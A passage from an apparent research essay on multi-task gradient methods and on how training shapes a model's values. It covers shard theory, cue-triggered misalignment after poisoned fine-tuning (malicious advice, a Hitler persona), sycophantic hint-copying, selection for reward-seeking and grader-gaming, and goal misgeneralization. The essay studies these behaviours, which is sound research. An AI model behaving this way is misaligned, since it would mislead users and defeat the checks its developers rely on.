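Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary when the losses are smooth, but as Sener and Koltun note, the reverse may not hold. Suppose one loss is x² and the other is (y − 1)², and training starts at x = 0, y = 0. The first loss is already at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Putting all the weight on that loss makes the weighted average of the gradients zero, so the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. But the point is not Pareto optimal, because moving y to 1 would minimize the second loss without affecting the first. Gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses would move y toward 1.

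A Pareto optimal point may still be a poor compromise. Liu and colleagues point out that MGDA and PCGrad can stop anywhere on the Pareto front, depending on where training started, so the resulting model may do very well on one task and poorly on another. When c is below 1, CAGrad avoids this by converging to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, which is also where ordinary gradient descent on the average loss would stop.

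PCGrad can also get stuck when two directions are exactly opposite, such as (2, 0) and (−1, 0), because each projection is then zero and so is the step. For two convex losses and a small enough step, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point of exact opposition. They consider exact opposition unlikely in practice because each step uses a random sample of the data.

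Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply, a combination they call the "tragic triad". They don't consider conflict alone harmful, and averaging the gradients is still the right way to reduce the total loss. But where the surface curves sharply, a whole step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than the slope at its start would suggest. In a toy problem with all three conditions and two curved valleys, Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, stalled before reaching the best point, and adding PCGrad allowed it to make progress again. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, ordinary training got stuck from two of five starting points.

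### Do the special algorithms help?

The papers that introduced these methods reported large gains. Yu and colleagues measured an absolute improvement of more than 30% on multi-task reinforcement learning problems, and Sener and Koltun's method beat all their baselines on problems with between 2 and 40 tasks. In 2022 two groups repeated the comparison and found that most of the advantage vanished when they set up training on the plain sum of the task losses just as carefully.

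*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares specialised multi-task methods with adding up the losses and using standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. No specialised method consistently beat this approach in image recognition or reinforcement learning. On one simple two-task benchmark, the confidence intervals of all the methods overlapped across ten runs. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting.

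Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights on the losses instead. No algorithm can beat well-chosen fixed weights when every loss is convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so an experiment was needed. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varied the share of French from 10% to 90%, and plotted the resulting front of trade-offs between the two languages. The results for PCGrad, MGDA and the other special methods all fell on this front. In most runs, the weights that the algorithms recomputed at every step barely changed, so the algorithms behaved much like a fixed weighted sum.

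When Romanian, which had far less data, replaced Chinese, a fixed 30/70 split gave the best test results on both languages, and the special algorithms did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues also explain how poor tuning could have produced the earlier enthusiasm for these algorithms. Searching only a coarse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed, so a carelessly tuned baseline can lose to a method that is no better.

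That dispute concerned small networks. The translation models started at 120 million parameters, and neither group tested anything like a current language model. Researchers have since revived the same algorithms for language-model training. The results there are more favourable to the algorithms but don't show that conflict was the main problem.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for 100 steps on two rewards at a time and computed a separate gradient for each. When the helpfulness and safety gradients conflicted, they used PCGrad's projection. In mathematics, where correctness mattered more than brevity, they projected only the length gradient and left the correctness gradient unchanged. When two gradients did not conflict, they partly evened out the gradients' sizes.

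Compared with GRPO on the combined reward, ORPG improved both scores rather than trading one for the other: average helpfulness rose from 5.11 to 5.59 and average harmlessness from 6.41 to 6.90. The mathematics result is harder to interpret. ORPG had the highest average accuracy, 66.7%, and the best score on a measure that combines accuracy and length across three token limits. But its answers to problems from the AIME competition averaged 4,613 tokens, against 2,541 for GRPO, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from longer reasoning. When Fang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on helpfulness and safety, evening out the compatible gradients helped more than resolving the conflicts did.

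Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied CAGrad to preference data in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They trained directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model, and used a separate loss for each objective. Plain CAGrad tended to over-correct in favour of the objective that the user cared about less, so they capped each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction uses 0.3 and 0.7, the cap reduces the 0.7 to 0.2, and the correction mixes the two objectives in a ratio of 3:2 instead of 3:7.

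On summarization and safety tests with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, this method produced consistently better trade-offs than the earlier reward-free methods it was compared with. The convergence theorem is a little disappointing, though, because it shows that the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero at any point where the method settles. In theory, the method can therefore settle only where plain training on the weighted sum could also have settled, although it may get there faster or reach a better one of these points.

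Conflict is common in language-model training. In *GUPO*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of individual prompts within the same GRPO training batch and found that 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%) conflicted. Batches with the most conflict tended to produce weaker updates, and some of those updates made the model worse on held-out data. Guo and colleagues therefore give less weight to gradients they estimate to be unreliable.

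Two directions chosen at random have a negative inner product half the time, so the 46.5% rate of gradient conflict is roughly what unrelated prompts would produce. A high rate of gradient conflict is therefore weak evidence that the objectives themselves conflict.

*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from projecting gradients in order of priority, in models that pick out and explain terms on shopping pages. The method also smooths the rewards, corrects biased user feedback and limits the updates, so the gains can't be attributed to projection alone.

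### From conflict to habits

All of these algorithms change how a network reaches a compromise. The case for separate habits depends on the network learning to tell contexts apart, which training on the plain sum can also teach.

Here is a toy version. Let z be a score for how blunt an answer will be, with

z = b + u·s,

where s is 1 if the prompt contains code and 0 otherwise. The weight b affects every prompt, and u affects only prompts with code. One signal rewards blunt code reviews, so it pushes (b, u) in the direction (1, 1). Another rewards gentleness towards grieving users, whose prompts contain no code, so it pushes in the direction (−1, 0). The inner product is −1, which means the gradients conflict.

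The two directions sum to (0, 1), so the pushes on the shared weight b cancel and the whole step goes into the weight that depends on context. As code reviews become blunt enough, their push weakens and b begins to fall. The network ends up blunt about code and gentle with the bereaved, which satisfies both signals. A question about tax, which neither signal covered, gets a gentle answer because b sets the default.

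A real network has to learn a feature like s and needs the capacity to use it. But when a cue reliably separates two tasks, using it lowers the plain sum of their losses, so gradient descent on that sum is likely to find it.

According to shard theory, values originate in a process like this. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022, first to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, describes these values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reward has strengthened. For example, when someone sees a friend smile at their joke, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. With repetition, this becomes an influence that is active around friends and favours spending time with them. Pope and Turner call each such influence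 a shard.

The Alignment Forum's *Shard Theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks. A shard is a computation that steers behaviour and becomes active in certain contexts. When it leads to reward, training strengthens it, so it is more likely to be active the next time the network gets a similar input. Several shards may be active at once and favour different plans. In a large network, some may be sophisticated enough to bargain with one another. AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope, describes the approach as looking for what AI training and human learning have in common.

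A shard can be a simple habit, such as a reflex to apologise, but it can also be a goal that operates only in some contexts, such as a shard that represents a friend's happiness and selects plans to bring it about. So under shard theory, a model can have several goals without having an overall one. The theory also fits the biological argument of Vamplew and colleagues that a single evolutionary objective produced animals with many drives.

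Gradient conflict explains why behaviour should vary with context, but not why separate habits or goals should cause the variation. A doctor may be blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients while pursuing the single goal of curing people. Similarly, a network whose only goal was a high grade would be blunt about code and gentle with mourners, because graders reward both. Separate habits and a single goal could therefore produce exactly the same answers on the training prompts.

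New prompts are more informative, especially those that share a cue with one part of the training data but ask for something different. If training produced a narrow habit, the cue should trigger the trained behaviour and little else.

### Bad behaviour tied to a cue

Researchers have run a test of this kind for a different purpose. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis, which is called emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to dilute the harmful data with ordinary data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that dilution can leave the bad behaviour in place but make it depend on a cue.

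In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Depending on the mixture, 10% to 30% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to recipes, each in an ordinary version and a version with a nautical theme. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture, but the nautical versions did for GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes.

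| Nautical version of the question | Misaligned answers | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck in the maritime industry | 4.3% | 0% |
| Which historical figures to invite to a seafood dinner party | 1.4% | 0% |
| What to do when bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% | 0% |

The toy network with weights b and u behaves similarly if z measures malice and s marks whether a prompt mentions the sea. Training on poisonous fish recipes alone would raise both weights, and the higher b would make the network malicious on every prompt. Adding harmless recipes lowers b again but doesn't change u, so the network remains malicious on prompts that mention the sea.

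The effect was much larger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them with and without a system prompt to format answers as Python strings. Without that prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With the prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%.

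Training on harmless data after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of the questions with the cue, and almost none without it. A developer who tested only without the cue would miss the remaining misalignment.

The cue can also depend more on wording than on meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping to keep the odd answers from affecting the model's usual character. Without the instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, even when a question used the distinctive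 answer format from the training data. With the instruction, they nearly always did. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led models to identify as Hitler at substantial rates, despite meaning the opposite. This seems easier to explain as a learned association with a few words than as the pursuit of a sensible goal.

Mixed training can leave behaviour bound to a context, but the behaviour is broader than a narrow habit. The training data contained nothing about theft, yet Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that a typical answer to the maritime question suggested stealing cargo from ships. A habit of putting poison in fish recipes would not lead a model to that answer. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learned "conditional personas", whole characters that appear when the cue does.

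Evans starts from the idea that a chat model plays the character of an assistant. A character who is kind and honest in everything except fish recipes would be very strange, and pretraining text contains few like it. A generally malicious character is more familiar, so training on malicious examples tends to bring that one out. Evans grants that networks can also memorise narrow behaviours and that nobody can fully explain why these models didn't. If he is right, the separate pieces inside a model may be few and broad. Each would be closer to a sophisticated shard than to a reflex, since it could act across many tasks and might have goals of its own.

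The results are also evidence against a single fixed set of weights, at least in these fine-tuned models. A model that won't recommend theft to people in general but sometimes recommends it to people who work at sea is making different trade-offs in the two cases. A defender of the weighted-objective view could add the cue to the objective, but the objective would then no longer predict how the model responds to a new cue.

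These experiments support only cautious conclusions. They used brief fine-tuning on examples chosen to be harmful, whereas frontier models are shaped by long reinforcement learning on many rewards. More than 90% of GPT-4o's answers to the nautical questions above were fine. On some questions, the insecure-code models became less misaligned as the share of insecure code rose, which neither simple dilution nor the toy network would predict.

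The recipe data also had a perfect cue for poison, because every poisonous recipe contained fish and no harmless one did. Real training signals seldom have such a cue. If poison had appeared in all sorts of recipes, no feature like s could have confined its effects. In the toy network, behavior that is rewarded across most prompts builds up in b, the weight that acts on every prompt.

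## The view that varied signals select one general strategy

In the toy network, the two signals pushed the shared weight b in opposite directions. Suppose instead that fifty kinds of task all reward the same behaviour, and that each has its own context-bound weight. Only one task pushes each of those weights, but all fifty push b, so b grows about fifty times as fast. People who hold the third view expect some patterns of reasoning to behave like b. Training on many reinforcement learning environments (kinds of task, each with its grader) should strengthen whatever reasoning earns reward in most of them, and the leading candidate is reward-seeking.

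### Selection among patterns of reasoning

The usual statement of this idea is the behavioural selection model, which treats training as a process that selects among patterns of thought. How common a pattern becomes depends on how much it leads to behaviour that makes training strengthen it, and on its prior, meaning how likely the network was to have or use the pattern in the first place. In this model, an AI's "motivations" are only a way of predicting its outputs from its inputs, and they need not be goals.

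Reward-seeking does well on the first criterion almost by definition, because a model that works out what its grader rewards and then does it should score well anywhere. *Physics of RL* adds that the model must be capable enough, the grader's criteria must be possible to infer, and training must not penalize the extra thinking. Beam's length penalty would violate the last condition.

A reward-seeker in this sense may pursue reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also behave well outside training, for example by choosing what a good grader would reward even when no grader exists. The argument also covers other patterns that are rewarded in enough environments, such as gaining power as a means to other ends.

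A network could in principle score highly without representing reward, by memorising a good action for every training situation. So the argument has to be about which pattern training strengthens faster, and from what starting point.

### The Price equation

Biologists use a formula, published by George Price in 1970, for how fast a trait spreads through a population under selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same formula for a language model in training. In the model's case, the population is the set of possible outputs, each paired with its prompt, and their probabilities replace the numbers of animals.

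Let P(o) be the probability of output o before an update and P′(o) its probability afterwards. The update multiplies the probability of o by w(o) = P′(o)/P(o). Let s(o) measure some trait of the output. For example, s(o) could be 1 if the output flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The average trait level before the update is T = E[s], where E is the average under the old probabilities.

1. The new trait level T′ is the sum of P′(o)s(o) over all outputs. Since P′(o) = P(o)w(o), this equals E[ws].
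2. The average of w is the sum of P(o)w(o), which is the sum of the new probabilities, so E[w] = 1.
3. The covariance of w and s is E[ws] − E[w]E[s], which is therefore T′ − T.

So the change in the trait is

ΔT = Cov(w, s).

The derivation assumes that the update does not make any previously impossible output possible. For example, if a grader rewards only correctness, an update might multiply the probability of right answers by 1.3 and of wrong answers by 0.8.

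| Answer | Before | Factor w | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, opens with a compliment | 30% | 1.3 | 39% |
| Right, no compliment | 10% | 1.3 | 13% |
| Wrong, opens with a compliment | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Wrong, no compliment | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The share of answers with a compliment rises from 50% to 55%, so the covariance is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. Compliments became more common even though the grader did not score them, because three quarters of the right answers had one, compared with a third of the wrong answers.

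Price's equation needs a second term when the trait is inside the network. An update can change the network's internal activity as it processes an answer, so the same answer can get a different trait score. The full equation adds the average of w times this change in score, which biologists call transmission. The term is zero for a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer.

The equation is an identity, so it would hold even if someone changed the weights at random. It implies something about training only when combined with an account of how rewards determine w.

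### Unrewarded traits that spread anyway

Soubki and colleagues call the spread or decline of a trait that the reward doesn't target "trait hitchhiking". They compare it with an experiment begun in 1959, in which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

Their first experiment is a simulation that uses a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action has a hidden, randomly drawn quality that alone determines its chance of a reward. The researchers also gave some actions a trait and set how strongly it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and less common when it correlated with low quality, although the rewards were the same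 in every version. A trait that no action has cannot spread, even if it would have led to high rewards.

The sum of the Price terms was guaranteed to match the trait's course exactly, and it did, because the equation is an identity and the researchers could list every action. Nobody can list every output of a real language model, so researchers must estimate the covariance from samples. In the simulation, using 64 or more samples per update kept the final error to about half a percentage point.

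The second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B". The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. Soubki and colleagues trained three copies in each condition for 100 updates.

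To measure sycophancy, they showed each trained model 512 questions with a wrong hint, then the same questions with a different wrong hint. The score is how much more often the model picks the first hint's answer when it sees that hint than when it sees the second. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it is bad at arithmetic, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

| Hints correct in training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
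|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The Price estimate, averaged over the copies in each condition, ended within 0.016 of the measured change. The table shows that copying appeared only where hints were right more than a quarter of the time, which is the success rate of guessing among four options. So this trait is not much like a floppy ear, because although the reward formula doesn't mention hints, copying a usually correct hint causes right answers, which training rewarded.

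Copying hints was also not the best strategy available. At 90% it earns 0.9 per question, while the copies trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. Two of the three copies at 90% still ended up following hints. A model can apparently settle on a strategy that is easy to find and earns reward early before it develops a better one, and the strategy it ends up with can differ between runs with the same reward.

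In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school word problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 of its internal features. They had extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separately measurable parts. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so the transmission term was zero. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and features that correlated with errors became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept rising. The estimated changes per update correlated with the measured changes at 0.98.

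That result matters for the general-strategy view because a habit of reasoning is also an internal trait and may not be visible in the answer. But the features were unlabeled, so nobody knows whether any of them related to motives.

Another limit, which Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, is that they need the model from after the update to calculate w, so they can account for a change but can't forecast it. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tries to forecast changes in one simple trait, answer length. It uses the inner-product test for gradient conflict, with average length in place of a second objective. It calculates the effect on length from the model before reinforcement learning and compares the result with early GRPO training in three settings. The calculation helps explain why answers usually get longer, and why a different prompt and token limit can make them shorter.

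Length is easy to count, but forecasting reward-seeking would require a way to recognise it, and the forecast would have to hold for thousands of updates instead of the first few.

### Reward-seeking against local skill

*Physics of RL* leaves real networks aside and asks under what conditions reward-seeking would win. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds. In some attempts the model reasons about the reward and acts on that, and in the rest it relies on local skill, meaning whatever it has learned about that environment. If p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, x the average reward of such attempts and y the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

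R = p·x + (1 − p)·y.

All three quantities change during training. Each kind of attempt improves in proportion to how often the model makes it, and both kinds can in principle reach a perfect score.

Gradient ascent on R changes the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p/(1 − p)), at the rate

p(1 − p)(x − y).

This is also the covariance between the reward and the yes-or-no trait of reward-seeking, so it is closely related to the Price equation. The last factor is the skill gap, so training doesn't raise p unless reasoning about the grader gets more reward than local skill does. The factor p(1 − p) means that a rare pattern spreads slowly even when it gets a high reward, because the model seldom tries it.

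In a single environment, then, reward-seeking can win out over local skill if it starts with a higher score and local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win from an equal start if the model gets better at it faster.

Adding training environments can favor general strategies over narrow ones because general strategies transfer. A model that learns to think about the grader in coding may start doing so in web search, while its skill at reading stack traces applies only to coding.

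A simplified numerical example shows how much this can matter. Reward-seeking attempts score 0.8 throughout. Local skill starts at 0.4 and rises steadily to 0.8 over 100 units of training, so the gap averages 0.2 over that period and then disappears. Reward-seeking attempts start at 1% of the total, and each unit of training adds p(1 − p)(x − y) to the log-odds. Each environment's push towards reward-seeking carries over to every other environment at a tenth of its strength, but local skill doesn't carry over at all. With N environments, the log-odds then move 1 + 0.1(N − 1) times as fast as with one.

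| Environments | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 4% |
| 40 | 13% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 60 | 96% |

The switch is sudden because the more often the model tries reward-seeking, the more often training can reinforce it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics and stresses how much the outcome then depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins.

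In this example, reward-seeking reaches one half at about 45 environments. If it starts at 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the critical number is about 500, and at 0.01% it is about 5,000. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relation from its fuller model, where the critical number of environments plotted against the starting probability is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. As long as the assumptions hold, enough variety makes reward-seeking win, however rare it is at first.

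The essay then varies the environments' starting rates and learning speeds, and places each environment at a point in an abstract space where transfer weakens with distance. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments in three arrangements gave the same general pattern, provided that reward-seeking had a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The critical numbers mean little, because the simulation rescales the distances to make the three arrangements comparable.

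### Variety at fixed compute

In the example above, fifty environments meant fifty times as much training. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between using more environments and giving the model more attempts in each one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the paper on 3 December 2026. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The Price equation gives the total change in a trait, whereas this framework is meant to identify which pressures caused it, so that developers can act on the cause. The researchers checked the framework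 empirically across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

The simplified case suggests why this might be so, and when it might fail, if we keep the same numbers but divide a fixed amount of training equally among the environments.

| Total training | Environments | Reward-seeking attempts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1 | 1.2% |
| 100 units | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 units | 1 | 1.2% |
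| 10,000 units | 10 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 units | 100 | 99% |

With the large budget and one environment, local skill catches up after 100 units, and the other 9,900 do not strengthen reward-seeking. Spreading the same budget over 100 environments keeps creating new periods in which local skill lags and thinking about the grader helps. With the small budget, spreading does not increase reward-seeking, because local skill never had time to catch up even in one environment, and most of the reinforcement now reaches each environment at a tenth of its strength. If the reinforcement of reward-seeking carried over between environments at full strength, variety would increase reward-seeking even with the small budget.

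In this toy case, the prediction holds if training is long enough to exhaust the local skills or if transfer is strong. Frontier developers train for a long time on many environments, so the first condition is plausible for them, but the length of a training run doesn't indicate how strong transfer is.

### Other strategies that might win

These results depend mostly on the transfer rates. If local skill in the first example also carries over between environments at a tenth of its strength, the gap closes faster by the same factor as reward-seeking speeds up, and the final rate is 1.2% for any number of environments. *Physics of RL* assumes its transfer rates rather than measuring them. It also assumes that transfers from different environments add up and that all attempts fall into two kinds, and it says that its details shouldn't be taken too seriously.

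A commenter on the essay points out that arithmetic probably generalises very well and has nothing to do with reward. The same is true of checking one's work, reading instructions carefully and noticing when a plan has failed. Varied training should strengthen all of these skills, so evidence that it produces general strategies is not yet evidence that it produces reward-seeking.

The most important rival is probably a disposition to do what the user asked. It applies in every environment, just as reward-seeking does, and when the grader rewards what the user wants, the two strategies earn the same reward and the skill gap between them is zero. Reward-seeking earns more only when the grader rewards something else, for example when a test suite accepts a hard-coded answer, or when the request is vague and knowing how graders score answers helps to fill it in. Better graders would therefore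 shrink the gap, however varied the training is. Beam's cheating veto does this as long as its judge catches the cheating and the model can't learn what the judge overlooks.

A further difficulty is that thinking about the grader takes tokens, and a model that has worked out what the grader rewards must still solve the problem. Another commenter argues that if reward-seeking is only an addition to local skill in each environment, training should not favor it and should keep improving the local skill. But if local skill is hard to acquire and reward-seeking performs just as well in every environment, training should arrive at reward-seeking from almost any starting point.

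*Physics of RL* makes the two skills independent, so getting better at algebra without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do algebra while thinking about it. This is clearly unrealistic, as the essay admits. It suggests a version in which local skill also improves the reward-seeking attempts, and expects training to favor reward-seeking more easily there. That seems right if the extra reasoning isn't penalized. If it is, shared skill would leave the two kinds of attempt nearly equal apart from the penalty, so training should favor the kind that reasons less.

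Selection can act only on what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model's exploration determines which motivations the reward evaluates. This fits the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, in which a trait could not spread if no action had it. A developer might therefore prevent reward-seeking by making the starting model very unlikely to reason about graders. In the simplified case, each tenfold reduction in the starting rate of such reasoning raises the critical number of environments about tenfold, so the protection has a limit.

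Varied training may also fail to settle on any single strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, and distinguishes generalists from "conditional policies" and "strategy churn", in which strategies keep replacing one another. Which of these develops depends on how easily the network can tell its environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same circuitry. The separate-habits view predicts conditional policies, so the two views describe different conditions more than they contradict each other. A large model could well have both general habits of reasoning and behaviour tied to particular cues.

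*Physics of RL* proposes measuring the transfer rates by experiment. Researchers would take a small language model and environments in which reasoning about reward is known to help. They would fine-tune the model to reason about reward at a chosen rate, then train it on one environment at a time to see what carries over to the others. They would then train on several environments at once to check whether more variety lets reward-seeking become dominant from a lower starting rate. The essay considers it hopeless to work this out from existing training runs, because too many things change at once. Researchers can at least measure whether finished models seek reward, and the first results differ. Apollo Research and OpenAI found a growing tendency to side with the grader during the training of OpenAI's o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in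 the open model Olmo 3.

### When the rewarded objective is uncertain

All these models assume that what each environment rewards doesn't change. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies selection when it does. In its main example, an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%. Within a generation, it rewards the same action for every copy of the agent. Copies that chose that action each leave m copies, and the others leave none.

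An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, since it is then right 80% of the time. But if all the copies do so, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. Let q be the share of copies that choose the task. The population is multiplied by mq in a task generation and by m(1 − q) in a conduct generation, so its average logarithmic growth is

log m + 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q).

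The population grows fastest when 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8 and so matches the environment's frequencies. Each copy is then right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but the population's typical growth factor is about 0.61m per generation, compared with 0.58m for q = 0.9.

Selection in this model produces a mixture of actions that varies by situation. The best policy takes both actions where people sometimes reward each, and never takes the task action where people never reward it. A policy with fixed weights on task and conduct can't do this, because if the task has any positive weight, high enough stakes make the policy choose the task action almost every time, even where people never reward it. Brennan and colleagues get better results from a learner that keeps a tally of what people rewarded in each kind of situation. Later training that rewards only the task gradually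 undoes this learning, though more slowly the more experience the learner has.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reinforcement learning, where selection is less severe. Under GRPO, an answer that gets no reward becomes less likely, but no single update eliminates the policy. The gradient follows average reward, which is 0.8 for always choosing the task and 0.68 for matching. Brennan and colleagues note that the best mixture can change when copies face separate outcomes or failure isn't fatal. Their model better describes developers who copy or discard whole systems based on the latest round's results.

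In the example, a copy that could predict which action the environment would reward would be right every time, and a population of such copies would grow by the full factor m. If the rewarded action is impossible to predict, reward-seeking by reasoning about the grader gives no such advantage.

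## The view that a training objective does not fix a model's goal

Supporters of the weighted-objective, separate-habits and general-strategy views all infer what the finished model should be like from what earns a good score in training. Supporters of the fourth view object to this inference because optimization theory describes scores on the training data, and models with quite different goals, or with none, can earn the same scores. Predicting a model's goal therefore requires further assumptions about which of those models a network tends to learn.

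### Base objectives and learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this view much of its vocabulary. It distinguishes what a designer or training process optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't trying to do anything. Likewise, an image classifier can have a low error rate without searching for ways to lower it.

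Some networks might run a search of their own, comparing possible plans and picking the one that ranks highest by an internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call that standard the mesa-objective, or in plainer words the learned objective. The formula that training optimizes is the base objective. If B is the base objective, M the learned one and π the policy, training looks for

θ* = arg max over θ of E[B(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[M(π | θ)].

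"Arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. The learned objective M affects the base score only through the policy it leads to, so two learned objectives with the same policy in training get the same score.

In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward depends on the lamp. A model whose goal is light and a model whose goal is button presses both press the button as often as they can. The data contain a clue to the right objective, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But training selects models by their outputs, which are identical here, so the network may not learn the right objective even from data that would let an observer identify it.

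*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of training situations. The paper proves that training in such an environment can produce a model that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof does not show how often this happens.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

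Alex Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, made a related argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Many people expected very capable reinforcement learners to be reward optimizers, because textbooks describe the purpose of reinforcement learning as maximizing reward.

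Turner replies that reward is a number the training program uses to change the network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about trash, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press buttons and neglect the trash, so a robot that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press it.

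Turner agrees that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, an obvious objection to this view, but points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain place, and that place is the only red thing around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the place and seeking red.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that their conditions fail outside small problems, because they require the agent to explore thoroughly enough to discover every source of reward, however remote or dangerous. Without that exploration, an agent may never learn to seek a particular reward, just as a person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it.

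The essay shows that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce a reward optimizer, but it does not establish how likely one is. It covers policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, and Turner concedes that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward because they help with both mazes and sonnets. The trash robot is also a poor model of a language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. Turner has since accepted that such thoughts are therefore already there for reinforcement learning to strengthen, and he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

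### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration with agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it and continued to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

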